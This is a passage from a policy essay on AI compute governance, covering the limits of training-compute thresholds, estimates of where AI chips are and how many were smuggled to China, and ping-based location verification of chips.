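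The leading companies have meanwhile increased their spending on compute. Our World in Data, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A compute threshold therefore works best against the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, who usually needs a very large run. Developers who reach it a year or two later can use a much smaller one.

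### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The arithmetic above assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues made that assumption because they lacked the data to test it, and they note that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

Some algorithmic improvements do little for small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. In his invented numbers, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If many real improvements behave like this, a group with 130 chips could not expect the same saving from a large company's method.

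*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives this idea some support. Patel and Han collected one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, reproducing a 10^26 FLOP run three years later would still take more than 4,000 H100s.

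The gap between twofold and sixfold is what we would expect if savings grow with scale, but it could have other causes. Patel and Han studied only published pretraining methods, mostly on easy multiple-choice tests, so they would have missed private advances and any gains from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. That would affect how quickly compute savings spread, because a rival can learn a trick from a published paper but has to rebuild, buy or steal a carefully filtered private data set. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that large training runs also need talented engineers as well as chips. Both obstacles would slow a small covert group more than a state, which can recruit engineers and steal data.

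None of this protects a threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP. If compute savings are greatest in large training runs, they should be especially useful to companies whose runs are near that threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

AI developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification that these totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

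Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He thinks a developer could remain at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

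When Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

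Falling compute requirements would soon offset a tenfold cut in the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months. At threefold a year this takes 25 months, and at sixtyfold less than seven. A government that adopted the 10^25 proposal would soon have to revise the threshold or accept that increasingly capable models would again fall below it.

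Anthropic disclosed an upper limit for most of its models without giving a figure for each one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that some of the mid-sized Opus models used less. He also gives a reason not to dismiss compute limits. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods developed since then cut the compute needed to a third, an equally capable model would still need 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and the missing figures matter because a limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered Fable 5 if it had needed only a tenth as much compute.

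The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three stronger or comparable unreleased models in August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model. The company's limit of 10^26 for "most" models does not indicate how much compute the November model took to train.

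FLOP counts are also somewhat ambiguous because they don't specify the number format. A chip typically performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch's database does not adjust for this. Two runs of 10^26 FLOP can therefore use very different numbers of chips, and a developer near a threshold has some room to choose a format that suits it.

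The disclosure also casts doubt on outside estimates. McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Epoch has no compute estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, and many of those are among the newest leading models. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to running about 270,000 H100s for 100 days. If estimates for other recent models are also too high, those models were trained more efficiently than researchers thought. Calculations that rely on the same estimates, such as MIRI's, would then understate recent progress.

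Hardware monitoring is weakened but still workable, because runs of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP still take clusters that are hard to hide. The problem is greater for plans that depend on a long gap between the frontier and what an unmonitored group can achieve. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would make training methods public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter on the same page concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers thought, so a pause could not last as long.

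The disclosure also gives a reason to look beyond single runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental compute while holding research labour (human or AI) fixed speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.4. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli reduces that share to less than half by accounting for the extra experimental compute a company would buy as its researchers became more productive, and concludes that the result favours rules that restrict research compute. The model's exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion does not depend on this equation. A threshold for individual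 runs misses research compute almost entirely, because a company can divide it among thousands of small experiments. A register of the company's chips would include the hardware for all of them.

### Capability added after pretraining

Reinforcement learning has made pretraining a poor guide to the finished model's capabilities. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks such as fixing a program, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Figures in Kaplan's article allow a comparison before and after reinforcement learning. The capability scores below are from Anthropic's index. A lower loss is better.

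| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within each company. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 clearly had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models, yet it scores 12 points below o3. The same problem undermines a limit based on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed.

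Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a law that counts the compute used in every stage of training includes it. But the scaling law for pretraining does not predict how much capability each extra operation of reinforcement learning adds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. By contrast, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability.

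Compute during use weakens the link further, although Ansari's figures for the effect were hypothetical. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, writes that some models now keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they ever had for one during training. Tillman expects this to make dangerous capability much harder to test for. An evaluator with a modest compute budget could find a model harmless when a user with a much larger budget would not.

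Long reasoning takes compute, however. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters may be able to run it, and governments might already be monitoring those clusters. A system that recorded only training runs would miss this inference.

### Distributed training

Distributed training lets developers spread the chips for a run over several sites, but it does not reduce the number of chips the run needs.

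In ordinary training, the chips exchange results over very fast connections after every small batch of text. If two sites instead exchanged a model's 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes, over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, each transfer would take about 19 minutes. A training step takes seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. If they merged every four hours, the same transfer would take up about 8% of the time. Compressing the data would reduce this further.

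Barnett cites continuing research on these methods by frontier companies and smaller groups, one of which pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another. Decentralised training has moved well beyond small experiments, though its runs remain tiny by frontier standards.

Distributed training most threatens rules that apply only above a certain cluster size. If a government monitored clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, a developer could split a run of 10^26 FLOP among about 30 clusters just below the limit, plus a few more to make up for lost efficiency. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the model they could train. A government could also lower the size limit, but it would then have to inspect many more harmless users. Internet providers could look for the traffic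 patterns of a distributed run, although a skilled developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for such operations directly.

A register of individual chips is more robust here than a rule about clusters, because someone who splits 30,000 chips into thirty clusters of 1,000 still has to buy all 30,000.

### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models often outperform older models many times their size, better data and extra compute during use can substitute for training, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She concluded that fixed thresholds would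 probably fail to reduce risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude proxy, but pointed out that a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it fairly cheaply. They would use it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer examination. Tests of those models would then determine what safety measures they need.

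The evidence from 2026 favours Hooker's position on the numerical threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses models that advanced the frontier, which any filter should catch. Her point about particular abilities has also held up. Even the single capability score that Ho and colleagues calculate leaves out large differences between developers. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a test of repairing real software, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Software skills matter more for cyberattacks than image skills do, so two models with the same training compute and the same general score could pose different risks.

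Heim and Koessler's defence holds if regulators are willing to lower the threshold. False alarms are acceptable in a first filter, because a harmless model only has to go through some tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since nobody may examine it at all. This supports Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the company has not said how many of its models would still fall below it.

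The compute needed for any particular dangerous capability is falling, so the threshold needs to fall too. Defining it relative to each year's largest runs would keep the number of regulated developers small, but the threshold would rise because those runs are growing. A threshold that tracked a fixed capability would fall quickly. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, a model that required 10^25 FLOP in June 2026 would require only 10^24 by the autumn of 2027, or about 290 H100s for 100 days. Many universities and ordinary companies could own a cluster of that size, so a developer who did not report a run would be much harder to find without a record of where the chips had gone.

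## Where the chips are

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Researchers use company accounts, customs records, satellite photographs, building permits and criminal cases to estimate how many exist and where they have gone. These estimates are the best available test of premise 3, that governments can count and locate the chips.

### From lithography machines to finished chips

TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to print circuits on silicon, which it cuts into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Each die needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to feed data to the computing cores (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*). Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Packaging plants then join the dies and memory into one unit. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through plants in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026),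 a news report on Epoch AI's customs research.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. A government could check reported sales against these estimates. A designer that bought enough memory for a million chips but reported selling 800,000 would need to explain the difference.

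Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's older share of over 90% covered only data-centre graphics processors. Google and Amazon design other kinds of AI chip, so an overseer who watched only Nvidia would miss about a third of new computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. TSMC makes TPUs too, so a count that began at the factory would include them.

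### The world's stock and its owners

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of these were running, assuming that buyers take about three months to install a chip.

Most of the stock is recent. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through the first nine months of 2026, buyers added roughly another 22 million H100-equivalents. A complete inventory taken on 1 January would then have covered only about half of the world's AI computing power by October.

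Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so researchers estimate them from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides revenue by price where possible. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and its main model cost $10,000 to $15,000. If all of that revenue had come from the main model, AMD would have sold at least 330,000 chips at the higher price or 500,000 at the lower. The actual calculation covers several models and runs many times, each time drawing prices and sales shares at random from plausible ranges.

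Less data is available on other designers' chips. You and colleagues estimate Google's chip count from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges production of the TPU. For Amazon, they estimate a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, judging that two campuses with about 1.3 million hold around half. For Huawei, they combine figures from outside analysts.

Most of the ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central figure, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI's *Changelog* entry for April 2026 describes an accounting error, a failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners. Correcting it removed around a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total.

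Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022 to Google alone. These five companies' records would therefore cover most chips. The remaining 29% of computing power is nearly six million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 clusters that could each complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

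The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. A regulator with a complete list of owners would still have to ask Amazon or Microsoft who was training what.

The United States is far ahead of other countries on every measure. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, listed 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's newer customs data give the United States 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. 何 reports an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, 18%, because many of its chips are weaker models.

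The two methods differ, so their rough agreement is some evidence for the estimates, although Epoch AI staff worked on both. The Chinese figures are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's cluster data, advises treating the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### Finding data centres from above

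The search for data centres described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* usually begins with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, researchers searched satellite images of Madison County until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared its buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

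Sharper pictures distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually spills outside, as rows of boxes with fans on the roof or beside the walls. Backup diesel generators stand in a line along the building, and there is an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also gives an idea of how much power the computers draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

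IT power is what the computers and their network use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. In Wisconsin they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

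Researchers calculate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. They often have to guess the chip model from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

Air-quality permits help identify data centers. Diesel generators pollute, so American companies normally need a permit for them, and the application may give the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner's name. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, researchers compared six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and chose 147.

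The method also works in China, at least for a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about the same as the capacity of the largest site in August 2024.

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Some of the gap is due to limited time and staff. Other sites are hard to recognise from above. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work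 harder for others to repeat.

Small sites are the bigger problem for oversight. Epoch AI warns that its search may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. A server of eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, so the 29,000 chips for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP need about 37 megawatts before cooling. A run of 10^25 FLOP of the same length needs less than four megawatts. Satellite imagery is therefore good for finding the largest companies' sites, but it could miss a cluster just big enough to cross either legal threshold.

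### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some owners a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

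The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracts some for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling, giving a central figure of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, giving a central figure of 700,000.

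The first figure depends on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80% (a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper limit), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. No direct evidence supports this assumption, and varying it within that range changes the figure several-fold.

Other estimates are similar, but they partly rely on the same work. The think tank CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale calculation from CNAS. CNAS (2025) relied partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called these data "patchy and likely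 unreliable".

Two alleged cases account for almost nine tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this is the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the diverted chips did. US officials had put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company long before the charges became public, so there may be other investigations that are not yet public.

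The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, while Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. The missing 50,000 were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China.

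C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, investigated Megaspeed in a study published on 9 September and found a web of owners who may have ties to China. It also searched public records for individual chips and found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found another 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 500 chips at the price the universities paid. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the indictments support this, since they allege the diversion of well over a hundred thousand chips, compared with the hundreds C4ADS identified from public documents.

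National trade statistics pick up larger flows. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, though more ordinary causes, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country, could explain part of it. An inspector can't use these totals to trace individual servers.

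These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which American rules generally allow, and chips waiting at the border. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

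### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, equivalent to 180,000 and 530,000 H100s. The two-year total is slightly more than the central estimate for smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has similar numbers, but the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000 for 2025. You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain.

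Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported memory for many of its Ascend AI chips. It allegedly obtained the dies through front companies, because American rules kept TSMC from supplying it openly. TSMC was the best place in the world to count AI chips, but if the allegation is true, the name on an order there did not reliably show who would end up with them.

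Huawei now depends on scarce memory and on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, where a large share of the dies come out faulty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

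These percentages matter less for oversight than for commercial competition. Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025, under 3% of the total in the table above, were enough for more than four clusters of 29,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). A register kept by Nvidia, TSMC and their partners would not include the chips Huawei makes in China. To track those chips, other governments would need China's cooperation or would have to rely on satellites and spies.

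### What a tenth of the smuggled chips could do

Someone who gathered 29,000 H100-equivalents in one building, a tenth of Epoch AI's low estimate, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days at the speed and 40% utilisation used earlier. This figure is cautious because it assumes 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers, the run would take about 50 days at the same utilisation.

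Smuggled chips are rarely held together in large numbers. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer with 300 H100s would need 26 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The smuggled stock also mixes A100s, H100s and newer models, and when different chips share a training run, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Gathering 29,000 chips would mean buying out perhaps a hundred owners, who presumably have their own uses for them, then finding 37 megawatts of power and enough fast networking to connect everything. Connecting the chips over the internet would avoid moving them, but every owner would still have to take part. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a paper for Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips and equates them to only one or two leading AI supercomputers.

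This is only partly reassuring. The largest alleged diversions involved tens of thousands of chips each, and nobody has shown publicly how widely the brokers dispersed them. The buyer with 300 H100s could also already complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a run of that size would match today's 10^26 FLOP run in roughly two and a half years.

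### What the counts can and cannot establish

Premise 3 holds well for large sites. The biggest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a small research organisation can follow much of the construction using purchased photographs and public permits. Outsiders can tell which companies and countries are able to train frontier models, and roughly how fast that ability is growing. This is enough for a government to know which developers should be reporting their training runs.

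Current estimates of where chips are cannot rule out a hidden training run. The accounting error that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 involved enough chips for 34 clusters of 29,000 each, and the gap between its low and high smuggling estimates is enough for 45. An agreement that depended on accounting for nearly every chip could not rely on figures like these, however carefully researchers compiled them.

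Governments could locate chips much better than researchers can, because they can demand serial numbers from manufacturers, invoices from dealers and entry to buildings. They would still miss some chips, including those already smuggled and those that Huawei makes for Chinese customers. For the rest, sales records show only who first bought each chip, and the Megaspeed case suggests that somebody also has to check that the chips have not since been moved.

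## Checking where a chip is

An overseer can check whether a chip has moved since its first sale by visiting the site, asking the owner for proof, or sending the chip a message and timing its reply. Researchers call the timing method ping-based or delay-based location verification. It is the simplest technical form of hardware monitoring, and engineers have already tried it on real AI chips.

### How a timed reply limits distance

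A "ping" is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it answers. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
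4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur bought the chip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen and the rest of China.

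An owner can slow a reply down but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Forwarding the messages through an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur doesn't help, because that computer still has to wait for the chip in Shenzhen to sign, and the random number stops the owner from collecting signatures in advance. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a deliberately delayed chip would have a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could prompt an investigation.

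Honest replies also take longer than the formula assumes, because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

A verifier can narrow the area further by assuming typical internet delays, but this makes cheating easier. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an adversary could use "dark fibre", private cable without the usual congestion, to reply faster than the verifier expects and make the chip seem closer than it is. The verifier can avoid this problem by basing the distance limit on the fastest possible signal. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier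 would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km.

The idea predates its application to AI chips. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two systems that time messages from trusted network nodes to check whether a computer is inside a given region. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) added digital signatures to pings and calculations designed to tolerate dishonest participants, and its developers built a working version.

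### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

GPS is far more precise than a ping, but it is a poor way to check on someone who wants to cheat. The receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so a smuggler can feed it false signals, for as little as $200 according to IAPS. Genuine signals are also weak and may not get through a data centre's walls.

Another option is to work out the chip's position from nearby phone masts and wifi routers, or from its internet address. IAPS compares the three approaches:

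| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS and similar | About 3 to 100 metres | Easy to fake; poor reception indoors |
| Phone masts, wifi or internet address | About 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure infrastructure; usually needs an added antenna |
| Timed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise; needs well-placed, secure landmarks |

IAPS thinks the first two methods might be good enough when a chip's owner is an international company that depends on its standing with regulators, but they are not good enough when the owner has a strong reason to lie. Export control mostly deals with owners of the second kind, and it often requires knowing only which country a chip is in, so giving up precision for security makes sense.

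### Demonstrations and accuracy

Developers have demonstrated timed replies on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, which suggests that a verifier could rent much of the network it needs. The developers did not have to change the hardware because the H100 can already prove its identity cryptographically. The demonstration shows that the basic exchange works, but not how well it would withstand a skilled owner trying to defeat it.

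The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill to require location checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles. CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 20 miles (32 km) and back in only a third of a millisecond, so that accuracy requires a landmark close to the chip and very little unexplained delay.

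The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. IAPS separates the "anti-smuggling" problem, where a regulator only needs to know that a chip is outside certain countries, from the general problem of finding a chip anywhere. It expects a solution to the first to be ready for use soon and says the second still has unresolved difficulties. Even the anti-smuggling problem is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, to show that the chip is not in China.

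Overseeing training runs would often require the general version. An inspector matching chips to the buildings in a register needs to tell apart two data centres in the same city, and an error of 20 miles is too large for that.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated that a pure-software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes higher figures to the same institute: 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years.

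The two estimates are compatible if the cheaper system covers only a few places. According to AI Frontiers, research suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a network around likely smuggling routes probably could be smaller. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 0.3% of the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, reportedly spent on imported Nvidia processors, so the servers are unlikely to make location checks unaffordable. But a server can only flag a possible problem, and investigators then have to find out what happened, often in another country.

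CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is a fuller assessment. It concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", a more cautious verdict than IAPS's. It also compares location verification with the main alternative, physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find in each. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

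This strongly supports pings over routine inspections, but it comes from a model, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert or how they would adapt. The advantage should grow as companies install more chips, because inspectors need more time to visit more sites, while a landmark can query another thousand chips at little extra cost.

### CSET's ranking and its reservations

Feldgoise and colleagues judged each method by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Repeatability matters because a chip that passes an inspection in January could be in another country by March. They considered five kinds of method:

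- **Physical inspections**, in which somebody visits the site.
- **Mail-in inspections.**
- **Video inspections.**
- **Inventory management tools.**
- **Geolocation**, which includes pings, GPS and methods that use the surrounding network.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), notes that the owner could fake video, for example, by staging the scene or generating a false feed with AI.

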